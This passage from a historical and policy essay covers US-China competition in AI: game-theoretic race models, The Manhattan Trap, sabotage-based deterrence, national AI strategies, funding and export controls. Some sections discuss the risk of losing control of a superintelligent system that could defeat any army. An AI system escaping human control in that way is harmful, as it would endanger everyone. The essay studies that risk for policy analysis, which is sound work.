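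A leader that underestimates its rival can lose the race. If it wrongly thinks it is 1.1 ahead, it will choose complete safety and score 0.5. A rival that is only 0.3 behind and knows the truth can then win with a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster falls to about 30 percent, but a government that hates its rival enough will still consider this a worse mistake than an overestimate. This may help to explain why officials tend to forgive reports that overstate a threat.

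The model is less informative about budgets because chance sets each team's capability, and no team can spend money to improve it. A threat report might still lead a government to spend more, but the model does not include that decision.

Writers on AI races have also worried that their own work could alarm governments as a threat report would. Brian Tomasik, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, recalled a friend's objection that discussing the danger openly might lead governments to take it seriously and start racing sooner. Tomasik thought the risk was small. He argued that films had already made powerful AI familiar, and that governments that thought about the problem decades in advance would have more time to negotiate. His first point was fair in 2013, although a film is less likely than an official report to persuade anyone to fund a programme.

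### Later models

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption by varying the "decisiveness" of a race, which is how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

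They found that, much as in the worked example, public information about capabilities leads states to compete less if it shows they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically if it shows they are close. On balance, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. That qualification matters because nobody knows how decisive a race to AGI would be. If second place is nearly as good as first, publishing accurate estimates of a rival's progress should reduce the danger. The 2024 journal version adds that overestimating a rival can lead a state to invest too much in capability at the expense of safety.

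*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time. Two states gain technical knowledge at an unpredictable rate, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a weaker but safer version, or deploy a more powerful but more dangerous one.

Their results depend on how hostile the states are and on the gap in capability between them. They compare the race to one between runners who might cheat by cutting a corner. A runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is level with the leader has too much to lose by cheating, but one who is a little behind may decide that cheating is the only way to win. When enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, the danger therefore falls if that state catches up. When enmity is moderate or the trailing state is very weak, the danger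 rises as that state catches up, because it was not willing to take the risk before.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the total risk, because a state that would have avoided a dangerous version of the technology may decide to use it once it is somewhat safer. Beyond a certain point, further safety improvements reduce the total risk, but greater enmity never does. A state may also deploy early to stop a more reckless rival from doing so, which gives governments that consider themselves careful a reason to hurry.

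Rivals may be able to avoid some races by making a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too wide nor too narrow.

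All these results depend on the assumption that precautions reduce speed or performance, and most of the danger they predict depends on the assumption that the winner gains a great deal at the loser's expense. If controlling an AI system also makes it more useful, or if several countries can share the benefits, states have less reason to skimp on precautions. But a government may compete for prestige even when the technology offers no decisive advantage, and Hatz cites a study of the space race that makes this point about the United States and China.

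There is little direct historical evidence on the central choice between safety and speed. Manhattan Project physicists considered whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations made this look extremely unlikely. Shulman and Armstrong point out that the episode therefore cannot show whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a larger risk of catastrophe.

The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker that responds to news about its rival. Earlier American programmes often did not respond to such news. The atomic bomb project, Kennedy's missile build-up and Strategic Computing all went ahead after officials learned that the rival was weaker than reported. Programmes acquire other purposes and supporters once they exist, and people who want money may repeat a threat they do not believe in. A model of government funding would need to account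 for both.

### The Manhattan Trap

By 2024 some Americans, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, were arguing that their government should race to build superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that the assumptions behind a race also make it self-defeating.

The case for racing depends on two assumptions. The first is that whichever state builds superintelligence first would gain a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, AI would have to improve very suddenly, because rivals could keep up or intervene if progress were gradual, and it would have to let that state defeat a nuclear power without suffering retaliation. The second is that states understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument and draw three unwelcome consequences from them.

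The first risk is war, because a Chinese government that expected an American project to destroy its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories involved. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed limited. China would have no such reason if it had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then it would not be racing either. The United States could try to hide the project, but the energy, chips and researchers required would be hard to conceal. China might also hold off because it still hoped to win, but the race would then have to be so close that the United States had no spare time for safety.

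Espionage makes the problem worse, because stolen results would erase the American lead, while security strong enough to prevent theft would give China more reason to attack. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union despite extreme security. A study by Toby Ord, which Hatz summarises, concludes that rival AI teams would stay close behind even a project guarded as heavily as Los Alamos, leaving researchers very little time to work on control.

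The second danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the sudden improvement needed for a decisive advantage would also leave the least time to develop methods of control. Losing control of a system would be most dangerous if it could defeat any army.

The third is domestic. The company, officials or project leader in charge of superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well as over China, which would make a coup much easier. If the project were fast and secret, the public and Congress would have little chance to prevent one. This risk seriously weakens the argument for winning the race in order to protect democracy.

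Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with payoffs like these:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 for each | 0 for the US, 2 for China |
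| **United States races** | 2 for the US, 0 for China | 1 for each |

With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that China will do the same. This threshold is very low because of the numbers chosen. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be at least one in two. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the United States would do better to race whatever China did. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about this payoff. A government that is confident of controlling superintelligence and not worried about war will value racing alone much more highly than Katzke and Futerman do.

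They also give an example in which a government would choose to build superintelligence despite the danger. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if it does not. It goes ahead because it considers the two outcomes equally bad. A threat report that raised the second figure from 5 to 20 percent would change the government's decision, and an agreement that lowered it again would reverse that change, provided the government could check that China was complying.

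Verification may be the weakest part of the argument. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which seems optimistic because companies develop their most advanced systems and commercial products in the same data centres. Shulman and Armstrong expected verification to require extremely intrusive monitoring of researchers and computers. They also noted that a state that cheated successfully might become too powerful to punish. The need for enormous data centres has made large projects easier to spot than they foresaw, but outsiders can find a data centre without learning what its owners are training there.

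Nuclear history offers mixed support for mutual restraint. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same study attributes the later success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to mutual vulnerability, which gave both superpowers a reason to stop other countries from getting the bomb. China might be similarly suspicious of an American proposal to stop AI development if the United States made it while ahead.

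Other critics question whether AGI would give a decisive advantage. In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of views on how AGI would affect the nuclear balance, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the United States has less reason to race and China has less reason to attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis.

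*The Manhattan Trap* also argues only against racing to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can try to stay ahead in technology generally without doing so. A government that funds AI research for economic reasons, or expects its military benefits to arrive gradually, can accept their whole argument and keep funding it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman treat an attack on an AI project as one of the dangers of racing. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace in "Superintelligence Strategy". They opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI because China might retaliate, possibly with a cyberattack. In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against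 a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, they wrote that such a project assumes "rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide", meaning the death of everyone.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power would be able to damage the other's AI infrastructure, so neither could expect to finish a bid for dominance and neither would attempt one. A state that saw a rival making such a bid could start by covertly sabotaging the rival's computers and, if that failed, go as far as bombing its data centres. The three still wanted the United States to compete in AI. They also called for more domestic chip manufacturing and for controls to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and other malicious users.

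The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because the AI version requires a state to act before its rival's project succeeds, based on intelligence about what the project can do. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack, and a nuclear explosion is hard to miss. There is no obvious point at which an ordinary AI programme becomes a bid for dominance, particularly when private companies do most of the work.

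Rendall and colleagues point out that existing tests of what AI systems can do are often inaccurate. Two governments could therefore look at the same project and reach different conclusions about the balance of power. A false threat report would then do much more harm than in the missile-gap years, because it could lead to an attack on a project that was never close to succeeding.

States could also make sabotage harder. Levin and Maas noted that an AGI project would not need to concentrate its people and equipment as physicists did at Los Alamos. A government could spread the work among several sites or secretly support private companies. But Katzke and Futerman argued that tighter security would probably concentrate the project in fewer places and make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

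Hatz describes another proposal, in which states would deter attacks on essential AI infrastructure by threatening retaliation, so that rival AI powers could coexist in relative peace. If China believed such a threat, it would hesitate to sabotage an American project, and the United States would have less to fear from starting one. So the threat of sabotage can deter a state from pursuing AGI only if that state believes its rival would risk war to stop it.

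## AlphaGo and the national AI strategies, 2014–2022

A few theorists modelled a race to AGI, but governments were mostly planning for narrower AI, such as programs that could recognise images, translate speech or help a commander weigh options. Between 2014 and 2022 the United States and China both drew up national plans for this kind of AI. Officials and military writers in each country cited the other's plans as a reason for their own.

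### The Third Offset

In November 2014 the US defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a search for a "third offset" strategy. An offset is a technological advantage that makes up for an opponent's larger forces. The United States had relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet army in the 1950s, and on precision weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. By 2014 China and Russia had precision missiles too. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, thought that AI and robots could restore the American lead.

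Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work was worried about Chinese and Russian missiles, not the two countries' AI research. In its budget for fiscal year 2017, the Defense Department planned to spend about $18 billion over five years on his Third Offset Strategy. Only around $3 billion of this was for machines that would work alongside people. Most of the rest was for older priorities such as submarines and guided weapons.

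Chinese officers followed the strategy closely. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, reports that China's military responded by revising its modernisation plans to invest more in AI. A paper from the Hoover Institution also concludes that the strategy shaped the innovation priorities of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, quotes Wang Li, who worked for China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that makes military electronics. Wang believed the Americans wanted to widen their lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up". An executive at the company that built the Atlas missile had made much the same argument during the missile gap.

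Articles like Wang's are better evidence of what Chinese officers and contractors wanted than of what the government paid for, because China does not publish its military research budget. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a Washington think tank's study of Chinese military writing, cautions that the PLA had no formal AI strategy and that its officers probably disagreed with one another. The CIA had overlooked the possibility of such disagreement in the 1960s, when it mistook the hopes of Soviet cyberneticians for government policy.

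### AlphaGo

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one in Seoul. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, built AlphaGo. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to check them all, so AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, then searched ahead from the best candidates. It had learned from the games of human experts and by playing against itself. Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, says in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that it won a decade before many experts had thought possible.

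Go originated in China, and more than 280 million people there watched the games online, as de Seta notes in an essay on Chinese AI. The PLA held seminars on the match. At one in April 2016, members of its Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, discussed what the result meant for decisions in battle. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) observes that the PLA usually learned from other countries' wars, but that a game had influenced its thinking on AI.

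PLA strategists reasoned that a program that could master Go might also help command an army. They expected today's "informatized" warfare, which depends on computer networks, to give way to "intelligentized" warfare, which would depend on AI. Some foresaw a battlefield "singularity", when combat would become too fast for people to follow and commanders would have to leave more decisions to machines. The comparison with Go has an obvious weakness, since Go players can see the whole board and can't break the rules. Kania found some Chinese writers who warned that AI was not "all powerful" and others whose enthusiasm she called perhaps irrational.

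In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, at Wuzhen in eastern China. The Chinese authorities banned websites from streaming the match live. They may have wanted to spare national pride, but Kania suggests Google's involvement could also have been the reason, since China blocked the company's services.

Between the two matches, the White House under Barack Obama published three reports on AI, two in October 2016 and one in December. According to the reports, the government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The October research plan also showed that the United States no longer published the most papers on deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo. The administration recommended more research but left office in January 2017 without securing a large increase in funding.

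### What China promised in 2017

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. It set goals for three dates:

| Year | Goal | Output of the core AI industry | Output of related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some areas | 400 billion yuan ($60 billion) | 5 trillion yuan |
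| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion) | 10 trillion yuan |

These were ambitious targets for what companies would produce, not government budgets. Ding cites a market estimate of about 15 billion yuan for the core industry in 2017, so the industry would have to grow tenfold in three years.

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of China's AI plan describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and says the major developed countries are using it to protect their national security. The plan's overview of China's situation names no rival and gives as much attention to slowing economic growth, an ageing population and public services. It also says AI could play an "irreplaceable role" in maintaining social stability. Elsewhere, the plan calls for military and civilian researchers to share their results. American reporters emphasised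 the rivalry, most bluntly in Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017).

The plan's translators read it differently. In DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, they argued that its drafters were mainly concerned with China's own problems and had included some passages to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. Ding likewise thought the main immediate motive was economic benefit. He also described a struggle between agencies for control. Four agencies had shared responsibility for an earlier AI plan, but the 2017 plan put an office under the science ministry in charge, and the industry ministry issued its own plan that December.

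### Was AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment?

Many writers have called AlphaGo's victory a "Sputnik moment" for China, but much of the evidence comes from a single New York Times article of July 2017. Two unnamed professors who had advised the government, and so were in a good position to know, told the newspaper that the Go defeats had influenced the plan. Ding and Axios both cite the article, and Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* summarises it. The investor Kai-Fu Lee popularised the comparison in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. In a passage that de Seta quotes, Lee conceded that the excitement in China "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik".

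The Chinese government had been interested in AI well before the match. AI was the eleventh item in the "Internet Plus" policy of 2015, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, began lobbying that year for a national "China Brain" programme. In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo's victory, four agencies issued a three-year AI plan, but they wrote it to carry out the 2015 policy, according to the opening of CSET's translation, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*.

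The 2017 plan grew out of a proposal called "AI 2.0" from the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The computer scientist Pan (2016) made the case for it in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*. He mentioned the shock of AlphaGo's win but based his argument mainly on the spread of sensors and data and on demand in Chinese cities, hospitals and factories. He also listed Japan's Fifth Generation project among AI's three great setbacks, and concluded from it that software should come before hardware.

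Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) records that the academy convened a committee of experts on 1 September 2016 to draft a strategy up to 2030 for the science ministry. This was nearly six months after Lee Sedol's defeat, so the match could have prompted the work. The first Obama reports cannot have prompted it, because they came out six weeks later. Analysts have noticed similarities between those reports and the Chinese plan, though, and the drafters may well have borrowed from them once they appeared. The match against Ke Jie came too late to matter much, since the State Council finished the plan six weeks afterwards.

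How much new money followed is unclear. In February 2017 the government added AI 2.0 to its list of science "megaprojects", which usually brings substantial grants, but critics of earlier megaprojects complained that ministries had merely repackaged existing programmes. Local governments were already spending for their own reasons. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan came out. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* argues that the state was following private companies that were already growing fast, and The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) suggests that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent may have helped write the plan.

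AlphaGo probably influenced the timing and prominence of China's plan, but did not start the country's interest in AI. The match gave leaders a vivid reason to promote a subject that officials, scientists and companies had been pressing on them since at least 2015.

### South Korea's AlphaGo fund

South Korea reacted to the same match much faster. Two days after it ended, President Park Geun-hye announced that the country would invest 1 trillion won, about $860 million, in AI by 2020. "Thanks to the 'AlphaGo shock,'" she said, Koreans had "learned the importance of AI before it is too late" (quoted in Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*).

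The motive was commercial. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, a trade press article from the same week, compares Korean companies with IBM and Google and warns that they were falling behind. Nobody needed to cite the military threat from North Korea to justify funding. An economist at Hanyang University later told the NZ Herald that officials had paid little attention to AI before the match, but that investing in it became a popular government catchphrase afterward.

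The match seems a clearer trigger in South Korea than in China, since Park named it as the reason and acted within days. But officials could hardly have designed a five-year programme in two days, so they were probably already preparing some of it. The comparison also weakens the military explanation of China's plan. A public defeat at Go was enough to prompt a large national programme in an American ally, so China's leaders might have acted only out of commercial interest and pride.

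### Estimates of China's spending

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general responsible for intelligence, estimated that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. The Air Force did not publish the method behind the estimate. Jamieson did not claim that all of the money came from the government or went to research, but commentators often treated the total as government research spending. A year later, for example, a column in The Hill compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research.

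Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, made a more careful estimate for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They started with the Chinese finance ministry's figures for all government research in 2018. To estimate AI's share, they examined two large grant programmes with published project descriptions and assumed that the share was similar in other research. The result depended heavily on how they defined AI. Of 594 planned projects in one programme, 22 explicitly involved AI or its methods, but 85 qualified if robots and "smart" infrastructure were included.

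Military research was even harder to estimate. Acharya and Arnold had to assume that science spending the ministry did not explain was partly military, and that the armed forces spent about the same share of their research money on AI as civilian agencies did. They concluded that the Chinese government had probably spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, and at most close to $10 billion. This was roughly in line with what the US government planned to spend in fiscal year 2020. They had low to moderate confidence in the estimate but were more confident that the total was not in the tens of billions.

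Some of the highest claims came from counting "guidance funds", through which Chinese governments invest in companies alongside private investors. By the end of 2018, officials had announced more than a thousand of these funds, with fundraising targets totalling over $1.7 trillion. Most were not for AI, many had raised only a fraction of their targets, and they usually planned to spend the money over as long as ten years. Companies could also spend the money on things other than research. Acharya and Arnold thought the funds might have put a few billion dollars into AI businesses in 2018, probably less.

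The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have edge over US* reported that CSET researchers later examined thousands of PLA purchasing contracts and found that China's military might be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more. The early figures had greatly overstated China's government research spending, but nobody outside China could show that its military was spending less than America's.

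### The American response, 2017–2019

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Robert Work, who had left the Pentagon that summer, said the United States was having its own AI "Sputnik moment", according to a news report cited by the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Schmidt expected China to catch up by 2020, lead by 2025 and dominate by 2030. These were the targets in the Chinese government's plan, which he treated as a forecast.

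In a study published the same month, Kania wrote that China still lagged in advanced research but might equal or overtake the United States, and she called for adequate American research funding. An article in the trade publication Shephard Media, *China's AI revolution threatens US*, turned this into a warning that Chinese AI could "effectively destroy the American military by 2030". Four months later, however, Ding's study compared the two countries' chips, data, research and AI companies and scored China at 17 out of 100 and the United States at 33, with China ahead only in data. He described the index as a first attempt, and it relied on rough substitutes for things that nobody had measured directly.

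In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding later predicted that important people would treat China as a "bogeyman" or a Sputnik-like wake-up call even if Chinese AI was weaker than the media suggested.

The Pentagon acted before either study came out. In April 2017, three months before China published its plan, Work set up Project Maven to use AI to analyse drone video. The department created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 to spread such methods through the armed forces. The centre's budget was $242 million in fiscal year 2020, and the department asked for $290 million for 2021.

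DARPA announced its AI Next campaign in September 2018, promising more than $2 billion over several years. The campaign aimed to move beyond systems that learn from huge sets of examples, towards machines that could explain their answers and adapt to new situations. The total included existing programmes as well as planned ones, so much of the money was not new. The agency's AI budget was about $410 million in fiscal year 2020, close to the $400 million a year that $2 billion would provide over five years.

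In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI. It told agencies to prioritize AI research and report what they spent on it, but it provided no money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* presents AlphaGo as China's Sputnik moment and faults the administration's response. By then Americans were using a story about China's alarm over American AI to argue for more spending at home.

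The National Defense Strategy of January 2018 treated China and Russia as the main long-term competitors and listed AI among the technologies to fund. The Pentagon's AI strategy of February 2019 cited both countries' military investments in AI. But Project Maven and the Third Offset began before China's plan, and the success of deep learning in industry would have interested the armed forces anyway. Chinese AI probably made the programmes larger and more urgent but did not prompt them.

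### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, with Schmidt as chairman and Work as vice-chairman. Its fifteen members included senior figures from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sold computing services to the government or wanted to. Schmidt later founded a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. In its *Offset X Evolved* (2025), the commission's former leaders recall warning in 2019 that AI and great-power rivalry together would test American military superiority.

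In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners concluded that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. They judged that China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within ten years if current trends continued. This was more cautious than Schmidt's 2017 forecast, since it still placed the United States in the lead and made China's success conditional.

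The commissioners wanted Congress to double civilian funding for AI research every year, from $2 billion in fiscal year 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. They asked for at least $8 billion a year for military AI research by 2025. They also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in making advanced chips.

### What Congress provided

Congress had already acted on civilian research through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, after Congress overrode Trump's veto. The act set up a White House office to coordinate AI policy and authorised more than $6 billion over five years, mostly for the National Science Foundation. The House science committee's leaders had introduced the bill in March 2020, after the commission published interim recommendations but a year before its final report.

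As with the computing act of 1991, the money itself had to come through annual appropriations. These seldom have a separate line for AI, so the best record of spending is what agencies report afterwards. For civilian AI research, the figures in billions of dollars were:

| Fiscal year | President's request | Authorised by the 2020 act | Commission's proposal | Reported by agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
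| 2018 | – | – | – | 0.6 |
| 2019 | – | – | – | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 1.0 | – | – | 1.4 |
| 2021 | 1.5 | 1.1 | – | 1.5 |
| 2022 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The act covered only some agencies, while the requests and reported figures cover all the civilian ones. Reported spending tripled in four years. Part of the early growth may come from better counting, since agencies had only just begun to report AI separately. The commission's plan called for $4 billion in 2023, but agencies spent less than half of that.

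Military figures are less reliable. For fiscal year 2020 the Pentagon highlighted a request of $927 million for AI. Acharya and Arnold cite an outside count of $4 billion for AI and machine learning research in the same budget, up from about $1.4 billion the year before. The difference depends on how much of a drone or surveillance system is counted as AI. The Pentagon's headline requests stayed below $1 billion in 2021 and 2022, which does not suggest rapid growth towards the commission's $8 billion.

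Fear of China helped win steady increases in research funding, but the sums were far smaller than advocates had proposed. The increases had bipartisan support, and technology companies, universities and researchers lobbied for them. Funding would probably have grown somewhat anyway as AI spread into medicine, energy and other fields that agencies already funded.

### The CHIPS and Science Act

Congress spent far more on chips. It had authorised grants for semiconductor factories in the same defence bill as the AI act, but did not fund them for a year and a half. The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Joe Biden signed on 9 August 2022, appropriated $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for manufacturing. Companies that built chip factories could also claim a 25 percent tax credit.

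The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided new money, and China was an explicit concern. Companies that accepted grants had to agree not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and two months after the act became law, the administration restricted exports of advanced chips there. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended much of this, but legislators had other strong reasons. A chip shortage during the pandemic had stopped car factories, and Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, made nearly all of the most advanced chips. Intel postponed a ceremony at its planned Ohio factory to press Congress to vote. AI was only one use for the chips, and some of the money was for older types used in cars and weapons.

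The "Science" half of the act began as a plan that senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young introduced in 2020 to compete with China in AI and other technologies. It authorised $81 billion for the NSF over five years but did not appropriate the money. Congress authorised $11.9 billion for the agency for fiscal year 2023 and provided about $9.9 billion. For fiscal year 2024 it authorised $15.6 billion and provided $9.1 billion.

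## The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project, 2022–2024

In October 2022, two months after Congress funded chip factories at home, the Biden administration set out to hold back AI in China. A new Commerce Department rule required companies to get a licence before selling China the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, or the machines for making advanced chips. It also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so the rule set limits on how fast a chip could calculate and communicate. Nvidia designed versions for China that communicated more slowly, and a year later the department restricted those too.

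Kennedy and Reagan had answered Soviet and Japanese competition by spending more on American technology. Export controls, by contrast, cost the government very little, because companies bear most of the cost in lost sales. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had explained the reason for the controls three weeks before the rule came out. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips, the aim Schmidt's commission had recommended in 2021, was no longer enough, and that the United States now needed as large a lead as possible.

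Officials publicly justified the rule by citing China's weapons programmes, military planning and surveillance, not AGI. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he considered leading in AI fundamental to national security because of the military and intelligence capabilities AGI would bring. He said this after leaving office and after AGI had become a respectable subject in Washington, so the interview is weak evidence of officials' private reasoning in 2022.

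The controls made it harder for Chinese companies to get chips. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, found that Chinese developers struggled to get enough computing power, although some rented restricted chips through cloud services, which the controls did not clearly cover. It also concluded that the controls had helped to spur significant additional spending on China's chip industry. In May 2024 a state-backed Chinese chip fund raised another $47.5 billion. However, China had been subsidising chips heavily since 2014, and the commission was not sure that all of this was new money.

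### ChatGPT and the turn to AGI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two months after the rule. It could hold a conversation, draft an essay or write a short program, and millions of people tried it within days. Until then, AGI had been the stated goal of a few companies and a subject that most officials avoided. In 2023, senators held hearings on AGI, and heads of government discussed advanced AI at a summit in Britain.

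ChatGPT, developed in California, drew Washington's attention to AGI. According to the USCC, it surprised China's AI industry and showed that the United States had a clear advantage. Americans who worried about China in 2023 and 2024 mostly feared that it would copy, steal or overtake what American companies were building.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

The most influential version of this fear came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. According to a reading guide from Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised concerns about its security. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He later founded a fund that invests in AI, so he now has a financial interest in the growth he predicted.

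His argument starts from a timetable, which he set out in the chapter *IV. The Project*:

| Date | What Aschenbrenner expected |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | AI outperforms people with doctorates in raw problem-solving and earns big technology companies over $100 billion a year |
| 2026–27 | Officials begin to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| 2027–28 | AI agents start to automate software engineering, and a government project is under way |
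| 2028–29 | AI systems rapidly improve AI, in an intelligence explosion |
| 2030 | Superintelligence exists |

*The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence would win wars. It compares the advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, whose weapons were 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and which destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. It argues that billions of automated scientists could produce a comparable gap within a few years, and that a country with that advantage might find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

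Aschenbrenner then argued that China could catch up, although he rated its best models as no better than those of second-tier American companies. China could already make chips of the same generation as the A100. In ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it might build the largest data centres sooner. It could also steal research from American companies, which guarded it so poorly that he expected key discoveries to leak within 12 to 24 months. The commission was more doubtful about chips. It thought China was unlikely to produce advanced AI chips at scale with its current technology, and many of the chips China made with older equipment were faulty.

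He based his case for a government project on a forecast of what China would do, and did not claim that it already had an AGI programme. He wrote of what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI", and advised Americans to assume that a full-scale Chinese effort would come.

Leopold Aschenbrenner thought private companies could not withstand Chinese espionage, and he did not want a chief executive to control what would in effect be the world's most powerful weapon. He expected the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (the ironic quotation marks are his) or to work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He called this a prediction, not a recommendation, but he also wrote that if a government project was inevitable,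 starting earlier seemed better. He cited the $6,000 that Fermi's group received in 1940 as an example of how slowly governments react.

### Whether a lead would buy safety

Aschenbrenner considered the control of superintelligence an unsolved problem that might require a pause of several months at the most dangerous point, or a large share of the available computers. He argued that the United States could do this with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead it would race on for fear of China. Once its victory was certain, the United States would offer China a deal in which it promised not to interfere in China's affairs and shared the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China accepted limits on its own AI.

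Others made similar proposals. The anonymous essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* compares Aschenbrenner's proposal with one from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wanted democracies to gain "robust military superiority" and then share the benefits with countries that supported their strategy.

A government with a lead in AGI need not use it to improve safety. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which a team that knows it is far ahead takes more care, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument. But a real government would have to rely on intelligence to judge its lead over a secret foreign project. Aschenbrenner himself imagined officials considering a three-month delay for safety when a report arrives that China has stolen the American system and is racing ahead. If they believed the report, they would probably cancel the delay, even if the report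 was false.

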